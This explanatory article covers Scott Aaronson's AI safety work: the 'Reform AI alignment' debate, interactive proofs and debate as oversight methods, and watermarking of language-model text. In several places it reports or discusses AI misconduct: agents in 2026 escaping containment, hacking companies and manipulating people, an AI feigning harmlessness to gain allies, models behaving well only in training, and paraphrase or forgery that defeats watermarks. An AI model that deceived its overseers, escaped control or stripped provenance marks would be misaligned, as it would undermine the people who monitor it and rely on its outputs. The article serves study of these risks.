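# Scott Aaronson's influence on AI safety and the turn of theoretical computer scientists to alignment

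## Scott Aaronson, his blog and the move to OpenAI in 2022

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who mainly studies quantum computing. In June 2022 he took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, the company that makes the GPT language models, and he has divided his time between the two subjects since. He has influenced AI safety by naming one camp in the field "Reform AI alignment", by developing a method for watermarking the text that language models write, and by trying to bring other theorists into the field.

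Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can compute, prove or keep secret, and what resources that takes. Aaronson's branch, complexity theory, sorts problems by the time, memory or interaction needed to solve them. He gives standard examples in The Texas Orator's *An Interview with Dr. Scott Aaronson*, from late 2023. The time a computer needs to tell whether a number is prime grows only as a fixed power of the number's length, so that problem belongs to the class P, for "polynomial time". A sudoku may take exponentially long to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid quickly, so sudoku belongs to NP. As a graduate student, Aaronson built the Complexity Zoo, an online encyclopedia of about 500 such classes, mostly because he could not remember them all.

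AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, including when no one can check their work. That last condition connects alignment to complexity theory, where researchers have studied since the 1980s how someone with little computing power can check the claims of someone with much more.

Paul Christiano turned to AI alignment before Aaronson did. Aaronson was a professor at MIT for nine years, according to his SXSW biography, and Christiano took his course on quantum complexity theory there around 2010. Christiano's course project grew into a paper with Aaronson on quantum money, a scheme for banknotes that quantum mechanics makes hard to forge. Christiano then did a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley under Umesh Vazirani, who had also been Aaronson's adviser, and left the subject for alignment. He helped to start OpenAI's safety group and later founded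 the Alignment Research Center, a small research organisation in Berkeley. Aaronson announced his own move to OpenAI in the blog post *OpenAI!* on 17 June 2022, remarking that he was following his student, the reverse of the usual order.

### Shtetl-Optimized

Aaronson has written the blog Shtetl-Optimized since 2005. Many of its readers also read LessWrong, the discussion site of the "rationalist" community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was warning about superhuman AI long before most computer scientists took the idea seriously. Aaronson gives no traffic figures in the posts and interviews about his move to OpenAI, so the evidence of the blog's reach is mainly who reads and quotes it. In September 2025 the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced a passage in which Aaronson described how GPT-5 had helped him overcome an obstacle in a quantum complexity proof. A year later, four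 days after Aaronson (2026) published *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) quoted it at length in a post of the same name on the blog Marginal Revolution. Two quotations are weak evidence of how many people read Shtetl-Optimized, but they put it in front of programmers and economists as well as theorists.

The blog has also been a place for debate. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) argued with the psychologist Steven Pinker in June 2022 about what ever larger language models would be able to do, and the exchange continued into July. The announcement of the OpenAI job drew 222 comments, some of them from alignment researchers with technical suggestions. The blog's openness also allowed someone to flood it that July with comments in the names of real academics. In *A low-tech solution*, Aaronson admitted that the campaign had left him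 doubting the authenticity of almost any text. He formed a "Committee of Guardians" to prevent a recurrence, as he explained in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022).

Comments on Aaronson's blog stayed mostly open for another two years. In July 2024 a new policy took effect, described in the notice under his 2025 post *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*. Every comment now goes to him as a private message, and he publishes a selection in consultation with the Committee, like letters to the editor. The blog is therefore less open than it was when OpenAI found him through it.

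### One year's leave, then two

Aaronson's job at OpenAI began as a joke in the comments on his blog. Several readers had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. One of them, he later told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked how much money it would take. Aaronson replied that money was not the main thing and that he would need a technical question, even a small one, that looked answerable and on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask Aaronson whether he was serious.

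Aaronson objected that he was a quantum theorist who had last studied AI around 2000, and that he had two young children, a wife with her own professorship in Austin, and a group of students. OpenAI met the practical objections by letting him work from Texas, visit San Francisco every month or two and keep 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre. When he suggested waiting for a later year, his recruiters told him, by his account to The Texas Orator, that this was going to be a really big year for AI, and OpenAI did release ChatGPT that autumn.

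Some critics suspected that OpenAI wanted his name more than his research. The day after the announcement, Aaronson conceded that he could not prove otherwise and said that people would have to judge by the work itself. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so he could not share the company's proprietary information on his blog.

Aaronson's leave was to last one year. When he spoke with Filan in 2023, he did not yet know whether he would stay longer, but by that November he was in his second year. He worked on what became the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Both men had resigned by May 2024, and the company was dividing the team among other groups when Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that his two years would end that summer as planned. He said he had never found "a smoke-filled room" where people laughed at safety, but admitted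 that he had mostly met the people who cared about it. After the leave, he returned to his university post, and he now runs a research group in Austin on theory and alignment.

### Why OpenAI wanted a theorist

Machine learning had advanced for a decade with very little theory. Engineers trained a model, tested it and, if it disappointed them, often trained a bigger one. In 2025 a commenter asked how a theory of alignment could get anywhere when deep learning still lacked one. Aaronson replied with the argument Sutskever and others had made to him in 2022, that "we tried it and it worked" is a perfectly good standard for capabilities but not for safety, where what can be proved starts to matter a great deal, even if it lags far behind what is probably true.

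The reasoning is that a test covers only the situations that someone thought to test. A translation program that fails on an unusual sentence does limited harm, and its makers can fix it. A system more capable than its testers might behave well during testing and badly afterwards, and its first failure could do harm that can't be undone. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, Aaronson describes the same fear about alignment methods supported only by experiments.

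The argument gives good reason to want proofs but no reason to expect them. Another commenter pressed this point, asking why proofs should be more useful to AI safety than the work of engineers. Aaronson replied that theory had created modern cryptography, so it was worth trying here, and that he had never been much of a software engineer. He also expected theory to play a smaller part than experiment. His own optimism in 2022 had rested largely on experiment, since researchers could at last test their ideas on systems such as GPT-3.

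### A weak verifier and a strong prover

Aaronson recalled in the 2025 talk that a family of theorems about checking most excited the alignment team in 2022. The team wondered whether these theorems could show how a weak but trustworthy verifier, such as a human, might force a powerful but untrustworthy AI to tell the truth.

The theorems concern interactive proofs, which computer scientists introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier limited to polynomial-time computation that a statement is true. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, and no prover may convince it of a false one, except with a small probability.

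A classic example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover shows the relabelling and the verifier checks it. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder because there is no obvious short proof. A graph with 100 points has more than 10¹⁵⁷ possible relabellings, and all of them have to fail. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, researchers had looked for a polynomial-time test in hundreds of papers and not found one.

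Interaction gets around the difficulty. Suppose a prover, Peggy, tells a verifier, Victor (the names used in the lecture notes of Mathew (2011)), that graphs A and B are not isomorphic. Victor secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B, shuffles that graph's labels at random, sends Peggy the result and asks which graph he started from. If A and B are not isomorphic, Peggy can compare the shuffled graph with both and will always be right. If they are the same graph under different labels, a shuffled A looks exactly like a shuffled B, so she can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers make Victor almost certain of a fact he could not have worked out for himself.

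IP is the class of problems that a verifier can check by such a conversation, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. By the theorem IP=PSPACE, which dates from 1990, the two classes are the same. Aaronson illustrated this for Filan with a superintelligent alien that plays perfect chess. It would be no surprise if the alien beat everyone, but more surprisingly, it could also prove to us in a short conversation whether White can force a win, and we would not have to trust it.

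The method behind the theorem turns logic into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes x times y, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and a whole logical formula becomes a polynomial, which can also take values other than 0 and 1 as inputs. Suppose the prover claims that a certain number of true-or-false settings satisfy a formula. That number is the sum of the polynomial over all settings of 0 and 1. The verifier asks for the one-variable polynomial that remains after summing over every variable except the first, and checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. Then the verifier picks a random number (from a large finite set, with arithmetic to match) for the first variable and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there. A prover that lied about the total has to send a false polynomial to pass the check. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the prover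 almost certainly has to defend another false claim, about a sum with one variable fewer. They repeat this until no variables remain, when the verifier calculates the last value directly from the formula and catches the lie. Extending the method to PSPACE takes further work, but this is the main idea.

### Debate

OpenAI already had a similar proposal. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game before a human judge. Each system answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

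Irving and colleagues' best example is counting primes. Alice says how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. She splits that half in two, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, this takes about 100 exchanges instead of about 10³⁰ separate tests. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play and a suitable polynomial-time judge, a debate of polynomial length can settle any question in PSPACE.

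This is the same class as in IP=PSPACE, but the proof is different. An interactive proof relies on the verifier's random choices to expose a liar, while debate relies on a rival debater. The proof for debate uses the fact that PSPACE also captures the problem of deciding who wins two-player games of polynomial length. Debate therefore needs opponents of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. The theorem also assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. Later work, including *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, tries to reduce the demands on the honest debater.

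The experiment in the 2018 paper was small. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With pixels chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest one had to commit to its false answer in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. Without that commitment, the figure fell to 74.4%, so the rules matter considerably. A digit classifier is also a poor substitute for a human judge. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whichever side told them what they already thought.

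### The missing statement

Aaronson spent part of his first year trying to apply these theorems to alignment and, as he told Filan, was "never quite able to make that work as more than an analogy". Each theorem starts from a precise mathematical statement, such as "White can force a win", which the rules of chess define completely. The trick with polynomials needs a formula to convert, and "This AI will be nice and will do what I want" doesn't provide one. In the 2025 talk Aaronson guessed that writing down a precise version of that statement might be 90% of the problem, though he still hoped that something would come of debate.

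Debate can get round this by replacing the formula with a person's judgement. But the guarantee then covers only what that person would decide after a perfectly played debate. No theorem about PSPACE can establish whether the decision would be correct, because that depends on how people judge. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that their result might not hold where people cannot formalise their own criteria for judgement.

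Aaronson recalled that in their weekly calls, Sutskever would listen to the latest technical progress and then ask for the complexity-theoretic definition of goodness, on which Aaronson never had much to report. Aaronson got further when he asked instead how people were likely to misuse GPT in the next year or so. One answer was that they would pass off its writing as their own, a problem he could state mathematically.

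## "Reform AI alignment" and how the phrase spread, 2022 to 2026

In November 2022, nearly halfway through his first year at OpenAI, Aaronson named the kind of safety research that starts with problems like this one. Critics were dismissing AI alignment as a religion, complete with prophets and an end of the world. In *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson saw some truth in the comparison but pointed out that technology advances whether or not anyone believes in it. He joked that if alignment was a religion, it was now big enough to have Orthodox and Reform branches, as Judaism does. Yudkowsky and his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represented the Orthodox branch. The Reform branch, as far as Aaronson could tell, included a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies, and he counted himself among them. He listed eight differences between the two branches.

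| | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What decides the outcome | A few elite engineers, in the next decade or two | AI together with war, climate and politics, which all affect one another |
| 2. The public | Most people can't understand the problem, so outreach has limited value | Winning broad public support for AI policy is close to a moral duty |
| 3. The main danger | An AI with strange goals that deceives people while it works to destroy them | At least as much, bad people using AI as a weapon, which could threaten humanity much earlier |
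| 4. Research on existing systems | Of limited interest, since their dangers are trivial by comparison | One of the only ways to learn which safety ideas are promising |
| 5. Speed | "Foom": an AI goes from harmless-looking to murderous in hours or days | A slow trainwreck that informed people see coming for decades and fail to prevent |
| 6. Prevention | A "pivotal act", such as using an aligned AI to impose worldwide surveillance | Such an act might cause the disaster |
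| 7. Mainstream science | Too slow, so safety researchers must reject its norms | Safety researchers must get it on board |
| 8. The power of intelligence | A superintelligence could work out how to get any physical resources it needs | It would also need electricity, ways to act on the physical world and probably human allies |

Aaronson said in the comments that he had only suggested his leanings and would have to argue for them later. But an academic who accepted the Reform views on existing systems, mainstream science and misuse could already start work without accepting Yudkowsky's forecast.

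### Data or a theory

Aaronson had been in contact with Yudkowsky's circle since about 2006 but had kept his distance from its cause. He told Filan in 2023 that he had seen no reason why machines could not become far more intelligent than people, and that this would obviously matter a great deal. But he could not see a way to make progress. Much of the work looked to him like theology, because it consisted of reasoning from first principles about what an almost omnipotent being would do.

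He generalized this complaint in a 2023 talk in Montenegro, also called *Reform AI Alignment*. He argued that a science generally needs either empirical data or a clear mathematical theory to make progress, because researchers need something external to show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing progressed for decades with hardly any experiments of interest to theorists because its mathematics was so clear. Deep learning made up for its lack of theory with enormous amounts of data. In Aaronson's view, alignment had neither until language models supplied the data.

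That is why he cared about research on existing systems. He asked Filan how people would ever align something more intelligent than themselves if they could not stop GPT from giving bomb-making advice. In the talk he listed problems he thought researchers could make progress on soon, including testing models for dangerous abilities, explaining what happens inside neural networks, and watermarking GPT's output.

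Aaronson wanted mainstream scientists to find alignment research correct, original and interesting by their own standards. This was partly for public relations, but he also saw science as a single structure in which each result builds on the rest, and said that research communities that break away from it tend to do badly. He named none when he made the claim, though he told Filan that string theory was an example of how hard it is to work with neither experiments nor a complete theory.

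The emphasis on misuse brought problems familiar to professors, such as students handing in essays written by GPT, into safety research. Aaronson also took the risk of human extinction seriously. In November 2022 he put the chance of it happening in the next century, from all causes, at one in six or more, and expected AI to have played some part if it did. But he thought it far more likely that bad people would misuse AI, or ally themselves with it, than that an AI would destroy humanity on its own initiative.

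### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who also worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote the most thorough reply. He called the first four contrasts a bit lopsided but basically right, and argued that the Orthodox were closer to the truth on those. He called the other four unfair mischaracterisations.

Kokotajlo agreed that the Orthodox worried mostly about a scheming AI. He estimated that people would be able to destroy the world with AI only about a year before AI could deceive and plan well enough to be a threat by itself, and he put the chance of their doing so in that year at around 5%. Aaronson guessed that the gap would be decades. The disagreement matters for what researchers should do now, because they would have plenty of time to learn from misuse over decades but almost none in a single year.

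Kokotajlo also agreed that it was hard to get feedback from the real world about alignment, but he saw this as a reason for pessimism. He asked what the failures of the image generator DALL-E could teach anyone about controlling an AI that might be deceiving them. Aaronson replied with examples of what he had learned in the past few years. A little reinforcement learning on top of a basic model had gone surprisingly far in suppressing bad behaviour. Researchers had also trained language models to lie and then found representations of something like their "true beliefs" inside them. The second finding is relevant to deception, though the models studied could not resist being examined.

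Kokotajlo and Aaronson disagreed less about speed than the labels suggest. Kokotajlo said that even Yudkowsky had often mentioned periods as long as six months. Kokotajlo's own estimate had been a few months to a few years, though he had lately moved towards the faster end. Aaronson remembered Yudkowsky's early writings talking about hours or days. He proposed calling anything up to a year "foom" and anything over a decade "not foom", which left much of Kokotajlo's range in neither category. Aaronson put himself firmly in the "not foom" group.

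Another commenter thought the whole Orthodox position depended on whether the first superhuman AI would kill everyone almost at once, leaving no chance to learn by trial and error. If it wouldn't, AI was one of many hard risks, and people could handle it as they handle the others. Aaronson came close to agreeing when he told Filan that in a sudden foom "it sounds like we're doomed". But he expected AI systems' ability to deceive to develop gradually, like their other abilities. As an example, he described how someone had asked GPT for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. GPT wrote one with a condition called "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson rated this as about the level of a preschooler, and thought people would be able to watch the skill grow.

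Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, denied that a gradual change would be safe. She argued that people would put AI in charge of one thing after another because it was better and cheaper, and would patch over any accidents. In the end they would face a civilisation of AIs that already controlled the machinery they needed to survive.

The last contrast, about the limits of intelligence, led Kokotajlo to ask how hard it would be for an AI to find human allies, which he thought might be the crux. An AI would need electricity and some way to act on the world, but the Orthodox view was that a sufficiently clever one could get these fairly easily, for instance by pretending to be stupid and friendly and then using persuasion or hacking. Aaronson still expected enormous bottlenecks. When commenters objected that charisma also comes from the brain, he asked why Fields medallists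 don't rule the world. If the people who do have power are the more intelligent ones, he said, then "intelligence" has come to mean the ability to get wealth and power. Kosoy replied that in this debate it had always meant roughly that, since it referred to the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, under uncertainty. Agreeing on a definition would not answer Kokotajlo's question, and in 2022 neither side had much evidence on it.

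### Objections to the labels

Other readers accepted much of the content but disliked the names. One commenter said that the eight contrasts divided people within the field's real groups instead of separating the groups from each other, since many people who did not expect doom were also wary of campaigning in public. A reader who scored himself on the list sided with Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one. The description of the Orthodox was also out of date in places. Kosoy pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised experimental work at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and that MIRI had its own project to train language models.

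On LessWrong, some readers complained that Aaronson had repeated the insult he was supposed to be answering, that alignment is a religion. They also thought the names were loaded, because "Orthodox" sounds rigid and "Reform" implies that something is broken. Aaronson had also joined one of the camps in the same post that named them. The best defence of the post was that it would show outsiders who had thought there was one camp that there were at least two, and lead insiders, who would agree with each side on something, to conclude that two was too few. At least one outsider commented under the post that he had assumed most researchers in the field were Orthodox, and now felt a little more at ease.

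One writer on LessWrong criticized the rule about data and theory, arguing that experiments on current systems cannot replace a rigorous theory of superhuman agents because nobody gets to experiment on such agents more than once. The writer retracted the post after Aaronson replied by email, but Kokotajlo's question about DALL-E raises much the same difficulty.

Aaronson's partial answer in the talk was to look for a small piece of the problem that theory can handle. To study the fear that a model will behave well only during training, he used a much simpler puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green", so the data alone cannot determine which rule a learner should adopt. Aaronson thought the solution had to do with sparsity, a preference for rules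 with few parts, which the design and training of neural networks already encourage. A theory of this would help to explain when good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it would not cover a model that deliberately behaves well to pass its training.

Aaronson also told Filan, more generally, that if today's models develop continuously into dangerous ones, today's safety methods should also develop continuously into the ones that will be needed. If there is no such continuity, he said, perhaps there is less to worry about. That last claim is hard to reconcile with what he said about foom, where progress is discontinuous and the danger is greatest.

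### How far the phrase travelled

Others were reaching similar views independently of Aaronson. In the same week, the theoretical computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman published a long essay on Barak's blog and on LessWrong. In a note added to his post on 22 November, Aaronson called the timing a coincidence and the agreement striking, and said that Barak and Edelman had gone into much more detail about which kinds of optimisation are relatively safe.

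In April 2023, Aaronson and Barak wrote "Five Worlds of AI", which sorts possible futures by whether AI progress fizzles out and, if it doesn't, by whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form and whether the result is good or bad. Aaronson used two of its names for these futures in the Montenegro talk. He described the AI ethics community as worried about "AI-Dystopia" and the alignment community as worried about "Paperclipalypse", in which an AI destroys humanity in pursuit of some pointless goal, and he presented Reform alignment as work for people with either fear. In a March 2023 post on why AI did not terrify him, one reason he gave was that he doubted, as a practical matter, the Orthodox doctrine that a mind's intelligence implies nothing about its goals.

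Few people adopted the phrase. Most of its uses date from 2022 and 2023 and come from Aaronson, from Filan, who opened their interview with it, or from people arguing about the original post. A later writer's "AI reformers" were a different group, who took AI's power seriously but favored governance as the remedy. The idea behind the phrase spread much more widely, but Aaronson deserves little credit for that, since by his own account a large fraction of safety researchers held it before he named it. One LessWrong reader thought he had only relabelled an old disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, for which the field already had terms.

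### Aaronson's change of view in 2026

In February 2026 Aaronson (2026) invited Nate Soares to Austin to speak and take questions about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. Seven months later, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in our lifetimes, and that he himself had been wrong. His reason was that sceptical computer scientists in 2006 used to say they would start to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved famous mathematical problems, and AI had done both by September 2026.

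This overturns much of the first contrast. In 2022 Aaronson said it would be extraordinary for anyone to forecast the whole future of civilisation from a single technology, and that he knew of no example. Now he saw no real doubt that the rest of our lives would mostly revolve around AI. He did not adopt the other part of the Orthodox view, that a few engineers will decide the outcome.

Aaronson changed his view of how fast AI would advance less than his tone suggests. The sceptics of 2006 had found it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would explode out of a hacker's basement without warning, and that has not happened. Aaronson heard the "first rumblings" in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of a decade earlier, and a decade is too slow to count as a "foom" by his own 2022 definition. Progress has still been much faster than the trainwreck he had expected people to watch for decades.

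The events of 2026 are harder to reconcile with his guess that misuse would come decades before any danger from AI acting alone. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July, and that agents in a similar incident at Anthropic manipulated people. These were not cases of misuse, because no criminal had directed the agents. The Anthropic case is also some evidence on Kokotajlo's question about allies, though tricking a few people is much easier than keeping control of a power supply. Aaronson was right that machines would misbehave in visible and limited ways before they could do anything worse. But he also expected people to be able to watch as this happened, and by Yudkowsky and colleagues' account the public heard about the OpenAI agents only at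 the end of July and learned in August how bad things had been.

The concession does not weaken the case for research on existing systems or for bringing in mainstream scientists. On public outreach, the Orthodox changed their position. Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a bestseller, and a congressman held it up in Congress. MIRI's researchers now argue in *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) that governments can avert the catastrophe if they act aggressively enough.

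Bensinger and colleagues also wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Aaronson conceded that Yudkowsky was right about how much AI matters, but wrote that there was still enormous uncertainty about what life would look like, and that people might succeed or fail in directing AI towards human flourishing.

He was no more explicit in several posts that autumn. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, written after AI proved the hypothesis, Aaronson (2026) described a conversation with his wife about a water leak. He told her that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to start improving itself, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months. She said they should still fix the leak. He did not say whether he shared the forecast. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my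 kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) said he was 96% confident that P and NP are different but gave no odds on humanity's survival. The next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that the past week was very much how he had always imagined the beginning of a singularity, and that he hoped it would be a singularity only for people who work on hard mathematical problems.

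## Watermarking the text of language models, 2022 to 2026

When Aaronson published "Reform AI Alignment" in November 2022, he had already spent months on the kind of problem he recommended in it. He wanted someone with a secret key to be able to show that GPT had written a text. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, from the same month, he said that most of the misuses he could think of required hiding GPT's involvement. A watermark would therefore make it harder to cheat on an essay, flood blogs with propaganda, or incriminate someone by imitating their style.

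He considered two alternatives. OpenAI could store everything GPT wrote and search the records later, but the search results might reveal how other customers had used it. It could also train a classifier to recognise machine writing. Early classifiers flagged parts of the Bible as possibly machine-written, and Aaronson told Filan he expected the problem to get worse. Language models are built to predict what a person would write, so their text becomes harder to detect as they improve.

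### The Gumbel scheme

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability p_i for every token i in its vocabulary, and the server normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson kept these probabilities but replaced the source of randomness with a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. For each candidate token i, the server gives this function the preceding four tokens and the candidate, and gets back a number r_i between 0 and 1. It then writes the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i).

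The exponent reduces r most for unlikely tokens. If p is 0.01, even an r of 0.99 shrinks to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If p is 0.5, an r of only 0.61 gives the same result.

The exponent 1/p_i makes token i win with probability p_i, the same probability the model assigns it. Without the key, the r's look like independent random numbers, so the chance that r_j^(1/p_j) falls below some number x is x^(p_j). Multiplying these chances for every token except i gives x^(1−p_i), because the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_i. The probability density of token i's own value at x is p_i·x^(p_i−1). The product of the two is p_i for every x, and integrating it from 0 to 1 gives p_i, the probability that token i wins. Statisticians know an equivalent rule as the Gumbel-max trick, which gave the scheme its name.

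To check a text, the detector needs the key but neither the model nor the prompt. It recalculates r for each token and adds up the values of −ln(1−r). In text written without the key, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the score averages 1 per token. In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r. When the model gives two tokens equal probability, the server always picks the one with the larger r, and the average rises to 1 + ½ = 1.5. For n equally likely tokens, the average is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n, which is about 2.08 for four tokens.

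Suppose a text has 200 tokens, each chosen from two equally likely options. Ordinary text would score about 200, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. Watermarked text would score about 300, about 7 standard deviations higher. With a cutoff at 250, the detector would wrongly flag fewer than one ordinary text in a thousand and would miss watermarked texts about as rarely.

If the model gives the next token a probability p of 1, that token wins whatever its r. The average score is then 1, as in ordinary text, so there is no signal. Even a 99-to-1 choice raises the average only to about 1.05. Nobody can therefore usefully watermark highly predictable text, such as a list of the first 200 prime numbers.

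Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows as (1/δ²)·log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token (how unpredictable the next token is) and α is the acceptable probability of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the number of tokens needed, while going from one error in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens were usually enough to detect the watermark.

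The five-token window is a compromise. Changing one word alters the r's of up to five tokens, so a longer window would make the watermark easier to damage. A shorter one would favour the same few phrases so often that readers might notice. With five tokens, the watermark survives if someone rearranges sentences or replaces an occasional word.

### Changing the probabilities

Two months after Aaronson's lecture, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published a scheme they had developed independently in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). The scheme uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a green list and a red list, and makes green tokens more likely. At the setting in their main example, a green token that was as likely as a red one becomes about seven times as likely as the red one. The detector counts green tokens.

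About 100 of every 200 tokens in ordinary text should be green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found an average of 159.5 in watermarked news-like text, and they detected 98.4% of the samples with a cutoff that should wrongly flag only about three human texts in 100,000. Most of the misses were passages the model had more or less memorised, which left it little choice of words.

The method is simple, and its designers published full details when Aaronson had given only an outline of his own. But it changes what the model writes. If "Obama" is red after "Barack", the strictest version forbids the obvious word, and the milder version relies on the word's high probability to outweigh the penalty. Aaronson told Filan that he and others had thought of shifting the probabilities. People were surprised that he could avoid doing so.

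Aaronson's slides from May 2023 listed a paper "in preparation", but other researchers went on citing his talks. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), for example, cites one he gave at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. In it, Gu and colleagues trained models on text watermarked with several schemes, including Aaronson's, and found that the models could learn to produce the watermarks themselves. A watermark could therefore lead people to accuse the wrong company, because a model without the key could write text that appears to come from another company's model.

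### Undetectable watermarks

Aaronson's scheme preserves the probability of each token, but someone who collects many outputs might still notice a pattern. The same four tokens always produce the same r's, so after a common phrase the model keeps favouring the same continuation. In 2023 Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed a watermark without this weakness. Gunn had been an undergraduate at Aaronson's university before starting a doctorate at Berkeley.

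*Watermarking for Generative Models* (Mantri and Wang, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, defines a watermark as undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage, however it chooses its queries. For any fixed text, the probability that the detector flags it must also be negligible.

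A watermark that meets both conditions is guaranteed to catch the model's output only if that output has enough entropy. If a prompt has only one possible answer, a person and the model would give the same text, so a detector would either flag the person's answer or miss the model's.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir treat text as a string of bits. If the model gives the next bit a probability p of being 1, the scheme writes 1 when a pseudorandom number u is at most p, and 0 otherwise. The detector adds −ln u for each 1 and −ln(1−u) for each 0. Ordinary text again averages 1 per bit, and the average excess in watermarked text is exactly the entropy per bit, measured with natural logarithms. To avoid reusing pseudorandom numbers, the scheme writes the opening of each response with true randomness and feeds that opening into the pseudorandom function. Once the opening contains enough entropy, it will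 almost never occur again, so the numbers that follow are almost always new.

The scores have the same logarithmic form as Aaronson's, but the definition and the proof were new. Aaronson credits Christ, Gunn, Zamir and Boaz Barak with insights "well beyond what I had".

Aaronson had also left two problems open in his conversation with Filan. The first was to design a watermark that anyone could check with a public key but only the company could insert. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues proposed a scheme for this in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), which cites Aaronson's plenary talk at that year's Crypto conference. The second was to put a watermark in the weights of a model that anyone can download. Christ and Gunn addressed this with Tal Malkin and others in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), which cites Aaronson's 2022 lecture.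 They proved that an attacker with limited knowledge could not remove their watermark without damaging the model.

The undetectability of these watermarks depends on cryptographic assumptions. AI systems found a number of cryptographic weaknesses in 2026, but the published ones do not break the pseudorandom functions that the watermarks need. In July, Anthropic announced that one of its models had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and in September engineers used AI agents to factor larger RSA numbers than anyone had publicly factored before. Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that they had restricted access to other findings, and outsiders cannot yet tell whether those affect the watermarks.

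### Edits, paraphrase and translation

In 2024 Christ and Gunn made an undetectable watermark that survives moderate editing. It uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits arrive wrong. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* describes codes whose output also looks random to anyone without the key. The model uses this output as its source of randomness, and the code treats later edits as errors. The scheme tolerates random changes to a constant fraction of the text. Its security requires stronger assumptions than a pseudorandom function does, including that a large system of equations is hard to solve when some of them are wrong.

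Aaronson knew from the start that paraphrasing the text with another AI would remove his watermark. A student could also ask for an essay in French and put it through a translation program, which would change every word and therefore every r.

Barak and Edelman, who had published their essay on alignment in the same week as Aaronson's, studied with Hanlin Zhang and others whether any scheme could do better. Their *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) calls a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the text significantly worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge whether a text is a good response to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can change the text in a way that preserves its quality often enough and can eventually lead to almost any other good response. The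 attacker needs neither the key nor a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

The theorem doesn't contradict Christ and Gunn's result, which covers only a limited amount of random damage. How far the theorem applies in practice depends on whether judging a text is easier than writing it. It probably is for a term paper, but someone who could recognise every good variation of a difficult proof might not have needed the model's help.

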